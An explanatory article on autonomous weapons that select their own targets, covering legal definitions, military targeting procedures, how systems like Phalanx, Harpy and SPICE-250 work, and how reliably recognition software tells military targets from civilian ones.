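# Autonomous weapons that select targets: speed, precision and who verifies the choice

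## What is an autonomous weapon, and what does it mean for one to select a target?

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The best-known example is the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy developed against incoming missiles and aircraft. It entered service in 1980, and more than twenty other states have adopted it. During an engagement, it searches, tracks and fires with no input from its operator.

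Until now, autonomous weapons have mostly fired at missiles and military aircraft, in places with few civilians. The legal scholar Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, expects that to change, because machine learning lets a weapon recognise more kinds of target in more kinds of surroundings. An incoming missile is a military target by its nature, so a system that detects one correctly has more or less chosen its target correctly. Whether a lorry on a road is a military target depends on whose it is and what it is doing there, so a system can detect the lorry perfectly and still choose wrongly.

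Two rules of the law of war bear on target selection. Distinction permits attacks only against combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage.

### Three definitions

The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the directive that governs autonomy in American weapons, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after someone switches it on, "can select and engage targets" without further input from an operator. To engage a target is to attack it. A weapon that an operator can override still counts as autonomous if it needs no further input to attack. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the 2012 version of the directive referred to a "human operator" and that the new version omits "human". This changes little, since the glossary defines an operator as a person.

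The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation most closely associated with the law of war, uses nearly the same words. In a 2026 paper that Sari quotes, it describes autonomous weapons as those that select and engage one or more targets without human intervention.

The third definition comes from Geneva, where states discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). An expert group there spent 2024 to 2026 drafting what it calls a characterization of lethal autonomous weapon systems. Its June 2026 draft described a combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by the human operating the system. The group agreed on a final text in September, and 128 countries supported it, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The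 conference that followed in November produced no treaty mandate, as JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported.

In all three definitions, the machine selects a target and attacks it without a person intervening in between. The definitions differ on whether to include the verb "identify" and on how to treat borderline weapons.

### Where the boundary runs

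The American HARM missile homes in on radar emissions. Ordinarily, a crew fires it at a particular air-defence radar that someone has already picked, and the missile follows the radar's signal to the target. Used this way, HARM is a semi-autonomous weapon, one that attacks only individual targets or specific target groups that a person has selected.

The Israeli Harpy also homes in on radars, but its operators can launch it into an area without knowing where any radar is. It circles, compares the emissions it receives with a stored library of hostile signatures, and dives on a radar that matches. Harpy is an autonomous weapon because people choose only the kind of radar it attacks, not the particular radar.

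The US directive is fairly exact about how narrow the person's choice has to be. It counts a particular formation of enemy tanks as a specific target group, but not a particular model of tank. The chair of the Geneva group made the same distinction shortly before the final text was approved, according to a United Nations transcript. The weapon falls outside the characterization if the people carrying out an attack have themselves identified a formation to strike, but stays inside it if they have named only a category and the system works out which objects belong to it.

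Whether a weapon is autonomous can depend on how crews use it. Some homing missiles lock on to a target only after launch. Under the directive, such a missile is semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that make it likely that the seeker will find only the intended target when it switches on. Sari points out that if crews widen the search area, the same missile begins to choose among members of a class of targets.

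The American and Geneva texts treat these dual-use missiles differently. The US definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on what its owner intends it to attack. The Geneva chair stated on the record that capability matters, rather than purpose or primary function. A missile able to search for its own targets would therefore meet the Geneva characterization even if its owner intended never to use it that way, and would stop meeting it only when personnel set the specific target for an attack. On that reading, whether the Geneva label applies depends almost as much on the attack as on the weapon.

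Decision-support systems are not autonomous weapons, because they recommend or rank targets for people and apply no force themselves. One such system, Israel's Habsora, reportedly cross-references telephone, imagery and location data, for example to check that a flagged phone is at a given address, and then suggests targets to analysts. At least one human decision comes between its output and an explosion, although Sari notes that automation can reduce such a decision to a confirmation. Landmines are also excluded, because a mine reacts to whatever sets it off without comparing it with anything.

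### Selection as a series of filters

In military practice, target selection is more like a long process of elimination than a single moment. Sari describes NATO's version, drawing on the alliance's doctrine. A warehouse that may hold ammunition can serve as an example.

The cycle begins with guidance, in which the North Atlantic Council, NATO's political governing body, approves the sets of targets that military staffs may work on, and the commander defines objectives. If ammunition stores are not among the approved sets, the warehouse is never considered. In discovery, analysts locate it in the area. In development, they describe it, work out its function and judge its significance, then add it to a list of candidates. Quality control is a check that the intelligence is accurate and current and that its sources are credible.

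Validation is the main legal check. Reviewers consider whether the warehouse is a lawful military objective and whether the rules of engagement allow a strike. They may place it on the target list, a restricted list or the No-Strike List. During prioritisation, the next step, staffs rank the validated targets, match weapons to them and assess proportionality, and the commander approves a final list. The last step is positive identification, in which the crew about to attack must confirm, by eye, electronic sensors or other means, that the building in front of them is the one on the list.

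For fleeting targets, such as a rocket launcher that drives out of a barn, NATO uses a compressed sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit, assess. Someone detects the launcher, pins down its position and follows it. At the "target" step, a commander with the authority approves the attack. After the strike, staffs collect whatever intelligence it yielded and judge the result. The criteria are the same as in the slow cycle, but people apply them less formally and may know less about the object when they fire. In a sudden firefight, the troops doing the shooting make the whole choice themselves.

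Machines already help at every stage. For discovery, the Pentagon's decision-support programme Project Maven uses computer vision to detect and classify objects in drone video and satellite images. Quality control has proved harder to automate, because judging whether a source is credible is difficult to reduce to a formula. Sari finds no system that automates the whole cycle, even at a headquarters with plenty of computing power, and thinks it unrealistic for now to expect one aboard a weapon.

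An autonomous weapon takes over the last part of target selection. Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Sari's shorter treatment of the subject, describes how people and the weapon divide the work in the case of Harpy. Before launch, people judge that active hostile radars are military objectives, build the target profile and set the confidence threshold. The target profile is the stored description, here a library of radar signatures, that the weapon compares with what it senses. The confidence threshold is the score a match must reach before the weapon treats an object as a target. After launch, the weapon searches, scores what it finds and selects one emitter.

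So the machine does choose, but only among the kinds of target that people have specified. In the slow cycle, validation, approval and positive identification are separate steps, with different people looking at the same warehouse. For a weapon like Harpy, a match with the profile replaces all three. If the profile is too loose or the threshold too low, no later check will catch the mistake unless someone has built one in.

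### The dispute over "identify"

This division of work explains why delegates in Geneva could not agree whether their text should say that an autonomous weapon "selects and engages" targets or "identifies, selects and engages" them.

In 2015 the ICRC treated identifying a target as part of selecting it. The first agreed conclusion of the expert group, the GGE on LAWS, listed identification, selection "or" engagement as separate functions in 2019. A November 2024 draft used "identify and/or select, and engage". In May 2025 the chair removed "identify", reasoning that nobody can select a target without identifying it first. That September, Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* recorded that several delegations liked the shorter version and a few insisted on including "identify". By December the group's *Rolling text* (2025) included the word again.

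What counts as an autonomous weapon depends on whether the definition joins the three functions with "and" or "or". If a weapon must perform all three, a state can avoid the definition by assigning one of them to a person. An officer who approves everything the machine proposes would then formally be the one selecting targets. Delegations that wanted a strict "and" feared that a looser definition would cover homing missiles that armed forces already use lawfully. At one session in 2025, supporters of "and" cited the 2019 conclusion, although it uses "or".

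It does not help that "identify" has no settled meaning. Sari counts at least five in the Geneva record:

- noticing that an object is there at all
- recognising the one target that a person picked in advance
- matching an object against a stored profile
- building that profile before launch
- classifying an object as a lawful target

A radar engineer and a military lawyer could both agree that a weapon "identifies" its target and have quite different events in mind.

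The December 2025 draft closed one loophole by adding that a system counts as autonomous even when people set the parameters of its targets. The June 2026 draft added the exclusion for attacks in which personnel determine the specific target. Before the final session, the ICRC (2026) called the resulting characterization workable and principled, and warned states not to narrow it.

Sari would still drop the third verb and read "select" broadly enough to include identifying, which seems better. If a person does all the identifying, down to the particular object, and the machine only "selects" it, the person has in effect picked the target, and the weapon is not autonomous in any interesting sense. The person has also picked the target if the machine identifies objects but a person makes every choice. Asking which filters people applied before launch and which they left to the weapon is therefore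 more useful than counting verbs.

### Approval, supervision, or neither

People can have different degrees of control over the attack itself. Under human approval, often called "human in the loop", the system attacks only if a person approves. Under human supervision, or "human on the loop", it attacks unless a person stops it. A weapon can also operate with neither, perhaps because it has flown out of radio contact, so nobody can approve or stop the strike.

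If a person genuinely approves each target, that person selects it, and the weapon falls outside all three definitions. A supervised weapon still meets them. The US directive defines supervised weapons separately, as weapons designed so that operators can intervene and end an engagement before damage becomes unacceptable. That definition sets no minimum time for intervening, so it covers a supervisor with two seconds as well as one with two minutes, even though their jobs are very different.

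### Three things people mean by "verify"

The word "verify" needs as much care as "identify", because people use it for checks that happen at different times and answer different questions.

Target verification means confirming that the particular person or object about to be attacked is a lawful target. The law places this duty on those who plan or decide upon an attack. The hardest part is individuation, which means establishing that the specific object in view belongs to a lawful category. Everyone can agree in advance that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives, but the shape on the sensor may still be something else, such as the ice-cream van in Sari's example. NATO's positive identification is a check of this kind.

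Engineers use "verify" to refer to testing. The US directive's section on "verification and validation" requires rigorous checks of a weapon's hardware and software, and realistic trials of the complete system against adversaries who adapt. Before certain weapons enter service, senior officials must also "verify", among other things, that trained operators can readily understand the controls. All of these checks concern how the weapon behaves across many engagements. A Harpy that matched signatures correctly in every trial could still encounter, in combat, a civilian radar whose signal resembles one in its library.

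The remaining sense is checking afterwards what the weapon hit and whether that was a proper target. This check comes too late for whoever was there, but it can lead someone to correct the profile before the next launch. It is easy to confuse with damage assessment, which armed forces carry out routinely and some weapons, such as Phalanx, perform themselves. Damage assessment establishes whether the weapon destroyed the object it fired at, but not whether it should have fired at that object.

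## How does the weapon get from a sensor signal to a strike?

Engineers have been automating the steps of an attack for decades. In 2021, CNAS, a Washington think tank, listed functions that the American military has automated in its weapons, including acquiring and identifying targets, timing the shot and guiding the munition to its target. Each step uses the output of the previous one, so an early mistake tends to carry through to the strike.

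### One engagement, step by step

A drone with a camera might search a stretch of countryside for mobile rocket launchers. Before launch, people would have chosen that category of target, built the target profile and set the confidence threshold.

First, a camera turns light into an image, which at this stage is only a grid of brightness values. Smoke, darkness or a dirty lens can spoil the image. A launcher parked under trees may not appear in it, and no later step can recover what the camera missed.

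The detection step lists the regions of the image that seem to contain an object. It can miss a launcher under netting or flag a haystack.

In classification, software compares each region with the target profile and gives it a score, say 0.87 for "launcher". *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, found that weapons did this rather crudely at the time, typically recognising tanks by shape and height, and submarines by sound. False detections rose significantly in bad weather or against a cluttered background. Developers have since moved from fixed templates to machine learning, in which the software works out distinguishing features for itself from many example images. The score still measures only resemblance, so a van with roughly the right outline gets a high launcher score, and nobody can tell from the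 score that it is a van.

The weapon then compares the object's confidence score with a threshold to decide whether the object counts as a target. If the threshold is 0.8, the weapon treats an object that scored 0.87 the same as one that scored 0.99. Unless the designers pass the score along as well, the later steps receive only the decision, without the uncertainty behind it.

Because both the drone and the vehicle may be moving, the software also has to track the vehicle, which means linking it from one image to the next. Tracking produces a path and a prediction of where the vehicle will be a moment later. It can fail when the launcher passes behind a barn or drives close to a similar vehicle, because the track may jump to another object, and the drone then follows something that may never have passed the threshold.

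A camera running at 30 frames a second supplies a new image every 33 milliseconds, and in that time a drone flying at 25 metres a second moves about 0.8 metres. If the software requires ten matching images in a row before it attacks, the whole test takes a third of a second and about eight metres of flight, which leaves a person little time to intervene. The ten images are also not independent checks, because they show the same vehicle from nearly the same angle in the same light. If the software mistakes a van for a launcher in the first image, it will probably make the same mistake in the other nine.

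To decide whether to attack or abort, the software checks the track against rules that people wrote beforehand. It may check that the object is inside the permitted area, that it still matches the profile and that no higher-priority target has turned up. It then issues a command to attack, keep searching or break off. This step goes wrong when the rules leave out something that matters, such as people standing nearby.

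Finally, terminal guidance turns the track into steering commands that keep the drone pointed at the object until impact. Wind or a sharp turn by the launcher can still make the drone miss. Terminal guidance does not normally recheck whether the object is a launcher.

### Phalanx: a track heading for the ship

The Phalanx naval gun responds to a radar track, a series of echoes that gives an object's position, course and speed. It can reportedly track up to six targets at once, according to Watts's submission to the British Parliament, *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*.

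According to SIPRI, the weapon classifies an object by checking whether it is getting closer, whether it will hit the ship if it stays on its predicted path, and whether its speed is within a preset range. The crew can adjust the speed limits. When several objects meet these criteria, guns of this kind generally fire first at the most imminent threat. Phalanx fires 75 rounds a second at missiles and aircraft, according to the U.S. Navy fact sheet *MK 15* (2021). At that rate, it empties its 1,550-round magazine in about 21 seconds.

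None of the three questions concerns what the object is or who owns it. At sea this usually does little harm, because something flying straight at a warship at the speed of a missile is very likely to be a missile, and the course and speed that trigger the gun also make the object dangerous.

Friendly aircraft are hard to tell from hostile ones. Many air-defence systems carry identification equipment that sends a radio query and waits for a coded reply, but SIPRI found it uncommon on close-in guns. The equipment can only confirm friends, because an aircraft that fails to reply might be an enemy, an airliner or a friend with a broken radio. Operators therefore load the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft into air-defence systems to mark zones where it is safe to fire. During an exercise in the Pacific in 1996, a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx gun shot down an American attack aircraft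 that was towing the practice target. Both crew members ejected safely, and investigators concluded that the gunnery officer had ordered fire too early.

The setting matters as much as the targeting criteria. The land-based version, Centurion, engages only incoming projectiles, while the naval version can also fire at fast boats. SIPRI thinks this is probably because wrongful engagements and collateral damage are a greater risk on land. The current naval version also has a camera, which helps it counter small boats, helicopters and drones. But a small boat approaching at speed is much weaker evidence of an attack than a sea-skimming missile.

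### Harpy: a radar that is transmitting

Harpy is a loitering munition that detects radar transmissions. IAI, its Israeli manufacturer, calls it "fully autonomous" in the brochure *HARPY* (2025). Palladyne AI, IAI's American partner, gives a mission time of up to nine hours on its product page, *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition*. The two companies formed a partnership to produce Harpy and related weapons for the American military, according to OECD's *Palladyne AI and IAI Partner to Produce AI-Enabled Loitering Munitions* (2026).

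The sequence is the same as the camera drone's, with a radio signal in place of the image and the signature library as the target profile. If the radar stops transmitting before impact, the weapon aborts automatically.

The abort makes sense because Harpy needs the radar's emission to detect the radar, identify it and steer towards it. The radar's crew can therefore defend against Harpy by switching the radar off. The attacker may not mind, since a silent air-defence radar cannot guide missiles at aircraft.

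A match gives Harpy less information than a track gives Phalanx. Phalanx reacts to something that is apparently attacking the ship, whereas Harpy reacts to a type of equipment. Sari argues that little is lost, because Harpy confirms its target by the feature that defines the category, a hostile emission. This slightly overstates what Harpy confirms, because its seeker only measures a signal, and people decided beforehand that signals of that kind are hostile. If both sides in a war have bought the same model of radar, the signal alone may not distinguish them. The emission also carries no information about what is next to the antenna.

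### SPICE-250: a picture

The SPICE-250 is a guided bomb made by Rafael, another Israeli company. It has a 75-kilogram warhead and glides up to 100 kilometres. It can navigate without satellites by comparing images from its camera with stored terrain data. In 2019 Rafael announced that it had tested automatic target recognition for the bomb.

*Rafael unveils new Artificial Intelligence and Deep-Learning technologies in SPICE-250* (Valpolini, 2019) reproduces the company's description of an attack. During the flight, the pilot selects a target type and allocates one target to each bomb. After release, the bomb uses its own motion sensors to navigate close to the target. The camera and recognition software then take over, and the bomb homes in either autonomously or with a person involved.

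Used this way, the SPICE-250 is semi-autonomous, because the pilot has chosen the target. FlightGlobal's *Rafael's latest Spice missile identifies its target using artificial intelligence* quotes a Rafael vice-president as saying that the weapon "can make out a target with no human involvement". But identifying an assigned target is a narrower task than choosing one. The weapon was not yet operational then. Egozi's *AI-Enhanced SPICE 250 ER Extends Rafael's Precision Strike Reach* has since described the SPICE-250 as combat-proven, but that does not establish that anyone has used it to search for its own targets.

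Sari's more demanding version is a thought experiment based on the weapon. The bomb is given several categories of target, such as mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled artillery, and has to find examples whose positions are unknown. It then ranks what it finds and divides its attack accordingly. Rafael has not ruled out something like this. When asked what happens if the bomb cannot find its assigned target, the company told C4ISRNET (*Israel's Rafael integrates artificial intelligence into Spice bombs*, 2019) that this was a matter for the user's policies and rules of engagement, and that automatic selection of a second target might become an upgrade if customers wanted it.

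The recognition software uses three-dimensional models of the target that the user uploads, along with deep learning, a form of machine learning that uses many-layered neural networks. In Rafael's example, it separates a convoy of interest from other vehicles that it has learned to ignore. The company acknowledges that recognition is more robust when the training data better represents the real target.

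The link between stimulus and lawful target is weakest here. The software matches what Sari calls proxy features, visible characteristics that stand in for the legally relevant ones. No pattern of pixels corresponds to "belongs to the enemy" or "is carrying ammunition". The proxy is fairly good for self-propelled artillery, since civilians seldom own any, although the gun might be abandoned or in friendly hands. An ordinary lorry's appearance is almost no help in determining whether it is a lawful target.

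Outsiders can't easily judge how well such software has learned its targets. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) examined the Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile whose algorithm was advertised as having trained on more than 800,000 images. They calculated that 800,000 frames would make a film lasting between 3.7 and 9.25 hours, depending on the frame rate, and they doubted whether that was enough. The comparison is somewhat unfair, as they half concede, because carefully chosen stills can vary far more than continuous footage. It would be more useful to know how many of the images showed civilian vehicles, from the angles and in the weather that the missile will encounter.

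Rafael also plans to use images recorded during attacks in later training, which could help the software keep up with an enemy who changes camouflage. But if nobody checks what the bomb hit, a picture of a civilian lorry may enter the next training set as a confirmed launcher.

IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025) advertises a weapon with a radar-homing seeker alongside a camera and infrared seeker, for use against "emitting and non-emitting targets". A radar crew can therefore no longer count on being safe after switching off its radar. But if the weapon continues on the camera alone, it no longer has the signal that tied the target to an air-defence system and can rely only on the target's appearance.

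### What a higher threshold gains and costs

Rafael leaves users to set the confidence threshold, which it calls target recognition probabilities. In an invented example, an area contains 40 rocket launchers and 60 civilian lorries, and the drone's camera eventually sees all of them. At a threshold of 0.6, the software accepts 36 launchers and 9 lorries as targets. At 0.9, it accepts 24 launchers and 1 lorry. The table also shows results for the same drone in a busier area with ten times as many lorries.

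| Lorries in the area | Threshold | Launchers accepted, of 40 | Lorries accepted | Share of accepted objects that are launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.6 | 36 | 9 | 80% |
| 60 | 0.9 | 24 | 1 | 96% |
| 600 | 0.6 | 36 | 90 | 29% |
| 600 | 0.9 | 24 | 10 | 71% |

Raising the threshold removes most of the false positives, which are lorries classified as launchers. But 16 launchers escape instead of 4, and each of them can go on firing rockets. The drone may also have to search for longer or fly closer to get better sensor data.

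The lower half of the table uses the same software and threshold as the upper half, but at 0.6 most of the accepted objects are now lorries because there are so many more lorries to misidentify. A threshold that works tolerably in an empty desert can be dangerous on a motorway. The score measures how closely an object resembles a launcher. The probability that it is one also depends on what else is around, so a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance.

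A high threshold also doesn't exclude false identifications that score highly. If the training images contained no ice-cream vans, the classifier might give one a score of 0.95, and the user could exclude it only by raising the threshold above the scores of most real launchers.

How strictly a weapon should screen targets depends on the consequences of missing a real one. A ship under missile attack may be lost if its gun doesn't fire, so a permissive setting is easy to defend, especially when few civilians are nearby. When a drone is searching a road for parked launchers, missing one is usually less serious, so the setting can be stricter.

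### An accurate hit on the wrong target

Manufacturers usually express precision as circular error probable, the radius around the aim point within which half the shots land. The Mini Harpy's advertised figure is under one metre, according to Army Recognition's *IAI's Mini Harpy loitering munition reappears with dual EO/IR and anti-radar seeker* (2025).

The other half of the shots land outside that circle, though usually not far outside. If the misses scatter evenly around the aim point in a bell-shaped pattern, the share landing within a distance R is

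1 − 2^(−(R/CEP)²)

where CEP is the circular error probable. At twice the radius, the formula gives about 94%. With a figure of one metre, then, roughly one shot in sixteen would land more than two metres away.

Precision here means distance from the aim point. If the weapon aims at a civilian van and hits the middle of its roof, the strike still counts as perfectly precise.

Suppose a weapon identifies its target correctly 80% of the time, as the drone did at the lower threshold in the quieter area, and hits whatever it aims at 95% of the time. Out of 100 shots, it aims 80 at correct targets and hits 76 of them. It aims the other 20 at wrong targets and hits 19 of them, and the remaining 5 shots miss.

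If better guidance raises the weapon's hit rate from 95% to 100%, the weapon hits all 80 right targets and all 20 wrong ones it selects, which is one more wrong hit than before. Reducing the wrong hits requires better target selection. A brochure that reports only the hit rate would accurately show the improvement but omit the additional wrong hit.

Precision still helps when the target is correctly chosen, because an accurate weapon can use a smaller warhead and is more likely to spare the house next door. The Mini Harpy's warhead, for example, weighs only 7 kilograms. Rafael promises "very low collateral damage" from the SPICE-250, but that depends on the bomb heading for the right vehicle.

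### What can change between lock and impact

The scene around a target can change after a weapon has locked on, meaning it has selected one object and begun to follow it. At its top speed of about 200 knots, or roughly 100 metres a second, the Mini Harpy covers the last kilometre in about ten seconds. In that time, a person can walk 14 metres and a car in town traffic can travel about 135. A bus may stop beside the target, or the soldiers in a targeted vehicle may climb out and surrender.

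The weapon reacts to a change in the situation only if the change affects what it measures. Harpy aborts when the radar goes silent, which guards against striking something that has stopped matching the target profile. But if a bus pulls up beside a radar that is still transmitting, the signal still matches and the attack continues. SIPRI found in 2017 that existing systems could not detect whether civilians surrounded a target. The only system it knew of that could recognise surrender was a South Korean sentry gun, by then retired, which could detect raised arms.

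A person watching through the weapon's camera might notice the bus. The SPICE-250 has a two-way data link, and Rafael says the user can abort the attack or redirect the bomb until a few seconds before impact. The Mini Harpy can also break off and attack again.

These options work only while the link to the operator does, and jamming is common in modern war. Ukrainian firms therefore sell modules for "last mile" autonomy (discussed by Wood and colleagues), which let a drone finish its attack after losing contact with its operator. Often the operator will already have chosen the target, so the module only has to keep tracking it. But the operator can no longer call off the strike, and nobody can notice if the module switches to another vehicle. An armed force could instead have the drone break off whenever the link fails, but then the enemy could stop the attack by jamming the link.

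## How reliably can machines tell targets from civilians, and how do people compare?

Software that searches for targets can fail by missing a real one or by flagging something harmless, and engineers measure these failures separately. The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of real targets the software flags. The false-positive rate is the share of non-targets it flags.

Neither number gives the share of alarms that are correct. Engineers call that share "precision", but for munitions that word means how close they land to the aim point, so the clumsier phrase "share of correct alarms" is harder to misread.

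### Why most alarms can be wrong

Suppose a drone surveys 1,000 objects, of which 10 are military and 990 are civilian. Its detector flags 95% of the military objects and 2% of the civilian ones. On average, it will flag 9.5 military objects and 19.8 civilian ones, so only about a third of its alarms are correct despite its 95% detection rate.

In general,

share of correct alarms = d·b / (d·b + f·(1 − b))

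where d is the detection rate, f is the false-positive rate and b is the base rate, the share of all objects that are military.

Catching more of the military objects barely helps here. Even if the detector never missed one, about two out of three alarms would still be false. To make 90% of the alarms correct, engineers would have to cut the false-positive rate from 2% to about 0.1%. The base rate matters just as much, as it did for the drone searching among 60 or 600 lorries. If 500 of the 1,000 objects were military, 98% of the original detector's alarms would be correct.

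A second sensor removes most false alarms only if it rarely makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose it has the same error rates and checks only what the first one flagged. If the two sensors err independently, about 9 military objects and 0.4 civilian ones pass both checks, so 96% of the remaining alarms are correct. But a van with the outline of a rocket launcher in daylight may have the same outline in infrared. If the second sensor also misidentifies half of the civilian objects that the first one flagged, nearly 10 of them remain, and slightly more than half of the alarms are wrong.

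### What recent tests measured

Published tests seldom report a false-positive rate for civilian objects. Most report average precision instead. A detector draws a labelled box around each object it finds, and the box counts as correct if the label is right and the box overlaps enough with one that a person drew. Average precision summarises what share of the boxes are correct as the confidence threshold drops and the detector finds more of the objects. A perfect detector scores 100%, but a score of 30% does not mean that 30% of the boxes are correct. In the usual version, the overlap must be at least half of the total area that the two boxes cover. A stricter version averages the results over required overlaps from 50% to 95%.

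In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested eight families of publicly available detectors on military footage from France and Norway. The footage was not public, so the detectors could not have been trained on it. The best scored 29.3% on the usual measure of detection accuracy. None exceeded 10% on the stricter measure for objects seen from the air that covered less than 32 by 32 pixels.

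These scores probably understate what an armed force could achieve, because none of the detectors had been trained on military images. Some of the errors that lowered the scores were also harmless, such as drawing a box that left out a tank's gun barrel. But the test was too easy in another respect, because a detector could have scored 100% without being able to tell a tank from a family car. The researchers had merged military and civilian vehicles into a single class to accommodate detectors that could recognize only civilian ones.

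Training on military images helps, but detectors still make many errors. Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, trained a small, fast detector on a collection of 1,700 drone images showing soldiers, tanks, radars and other military objects. Depending on the version of the images, between 62% and 75% of its alarms were correct, and it found between 56% and 67% of the objects. It needed about 10 milliseconds per image, which is faster than any person could manage.

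Even these figures may overstate the detector's accuracy. The "thermal" and "night vision" images were ordinary photographs that the researchers had recoloured, whereas a real thermal camera records heat. The photographs also came from military scenes. The share of correct alarms would fall over ordinary countryside, where nearly everything is civilian.

Software does better when someone has already found the vehicle and supplies a clear photograph. In *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025) gave several models photographs of 18 types of military vehicle, including the T-72 and T-90 tanks. The models match pictures to written descriptions, and the best one named the right type 88.5% of the time without special training. The test included no civilian vehicles, so it did not measure whether the models could tell a tank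 from a bus.

Older figures are even harder to interpret. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeated a report that Maven's software recognised people, vehicles and building types with about 80% accuracy a week into its first combat trials, which began in late 2017. The figure does not show how many of the errors were missed objects and how many were mislabelled ones.

So these tests don't measure how often a detector flags a civilian vehicle as a military one in ordinary traffic, the number the base-rate calculation depends on most. Armed forces may know this rate for their own systems. Outsiders can say with more confidence that performance drops when conditions change, and by roughly how much.

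### New places and new angles

Synthetic aperture radar makes pictures of the ground from radar echoes, and works at night and through cloud. For more than 25 years, researchers have tested vehicle recognition on a collection of these pictures called MSTAR, which shows ten types of vehicle. Modern software scores about 99% on this test. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), which introduced a larger collection, found that more than half of the studies in the field still relied on MSTAR.

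Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanked out the middle of each MSTAR picture, removing the vehicle and leaving only a thin frame of ground. The software still named the right vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. It had learned patterns in the surrounding ground that happened to go with each type of vehicle. Researchers had known about this weakness since 2004, so people should have been less impressed by the 99% scores.

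Shaya then used the newer collection, which shows 40 models of civilian vehicle in several kinds of surroundings. The software trained on pictures taken on sandstone and bare soil. The table shows how often it named the right model in those surroundings and in new ones (a factory area, a town and a wood). Random guessing would be right 2.5% of the time.

| What the software received | Familiar surroundings | New surroundings |
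|---|---|---|
| The whole picture | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Only the background | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Only the vehicle and the area close around it | 94.7% | 30.8% |

Removing most of the background improved the software's results in the new surroundings, so the background had been causing some of the errors. But this recovered only a small part of the loss. A model first trained on about 180,000 radar images did no better, scoring 16.8% on whole pictures from new places.

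The size of this drop in accuracy matters for weapons, because anyone who had tested the software only in familiar surroundings would have expected it to be right 97% of the time. But a weapon would not necessarily strike the wrong vehicle three times out of four. Picking one model out of 40 is harder than separating tanks from cars, and confusing two makes of lorry would not matter to a weapon looking for neither.

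The radar's viewing angle had a similar effect. Software trained at one downward angle was right 83% to 89% of the time at that angle. On average, accuracy fell to 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45. Adding angles did not help when the total number of training pictures stayed the same, because each angle then had fewer pictures.

The most worrying errors came from uneven training data. When no vehicle type had training pictures from near the test angle, accuracy was 22.4%. When only a few types lacked them, accuracy on those types fell to 9.0%, and the software misidentified most of their pictures as types that had them. All the vehicles in this test were civilian. A weapon's training library would presumably cover military vehicles better than civilian ones, so the same tendency would lead the software to misidentify civilian vehicles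 as targets.

Rain can make a vehicle harder to recognize than a solid obstacle does. When van Woerden and colleagues covered 80% of each photograph with broad bars, one model's accuracy fell by about 22 percentage points, compared with 60 points when they covered the same share with thin streaks imitating rain. The bars left large pieces of the vehicle intact, while the streaks broke up the whole vehicle.

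Extra training did not fix this. Retraining the last stage of another model on military vehicles raised its accuracy on clear photographs from 55.6% to 88.0%. But as the researchers added increasing amounts of simulated snow, the share of that accuracy the model kept, on average, fell from 54% before retraining to 36% afterwards, which they describe as a loss of robustness. Together, these figures imply an average accuracy in snow of about 30% before retraining and 32% afterwards, so retraining made little difference in snow. A buyer who saw only the results on clear photographs would have thought the software much improved.

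ARI, an American policy group, reported in April 2026 that Maven's image recognition had been trained on pictures from the Middle East, chiefly Afghanistan. When American personnel tried to use it to follow refugee movements in Ukraine after the Russian invasion, it was of little use until they added satellite pictures of Ukraine to its training data. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) concludes more broadly that data from one conflict may be unsuitable for testing a system meant for another.

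Engineers can sometimes prepare software for a new place before a war starts there. Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, used software to generate aerial images resembling the new area. Detectors trained on these images scored 4% to 23% better than detectors trained only on the original area. This works if somebody knows beforehand where the weapon will go and what that place looks like.

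### Camouflage, decoys and tape

Enemies also change the conditions on purpose, for example by camouflaging vehicles. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 360 photographs of military vehicles without camouflage. Its mean average precision, averaged over the vehicle types, was 86.6 on similar photographs and 56.8 on photographs of camouflaged vehicles.

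Branches and netting reduced the detector's performance most, because they break up a vehicle's outline. Multi-spectral camouflage, a specialised military covering, had less effect because it changes a vehicle's surface but leaves its shape recognisable. The photographs were close-ups in which the vehicle was usually easy to see, and the detector mainly had difficulty identifying its type. From a drone's height, it would also have to find the vehicle.

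The researchers then had image-generating software add camouflage to the training photographs. This raised the score to 69.9, recovering a bit less than half of the loss. Drawing plain black bars across the photographs instead raised it to 62.6, so part of the benefit came from practice with half-hidden vehicles. When the team tuned the process for multi-spectral camouflage, the detector improved on that kind but got worse on camouflage overall, which would benefit an enemy who keeps changing camouflage.

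Camouflage mostly causes weapons to overlook targets. It becomes a danger to civilians if a user lowers the confidence threshold to find the hidden vehicles, because the weapon will then also accept more civilian vehicles as targets. Decoys cause false alarms directly. Usually the attacker only wastes a weapon on an inflatable tank, but the strike may also harm people living nearby.

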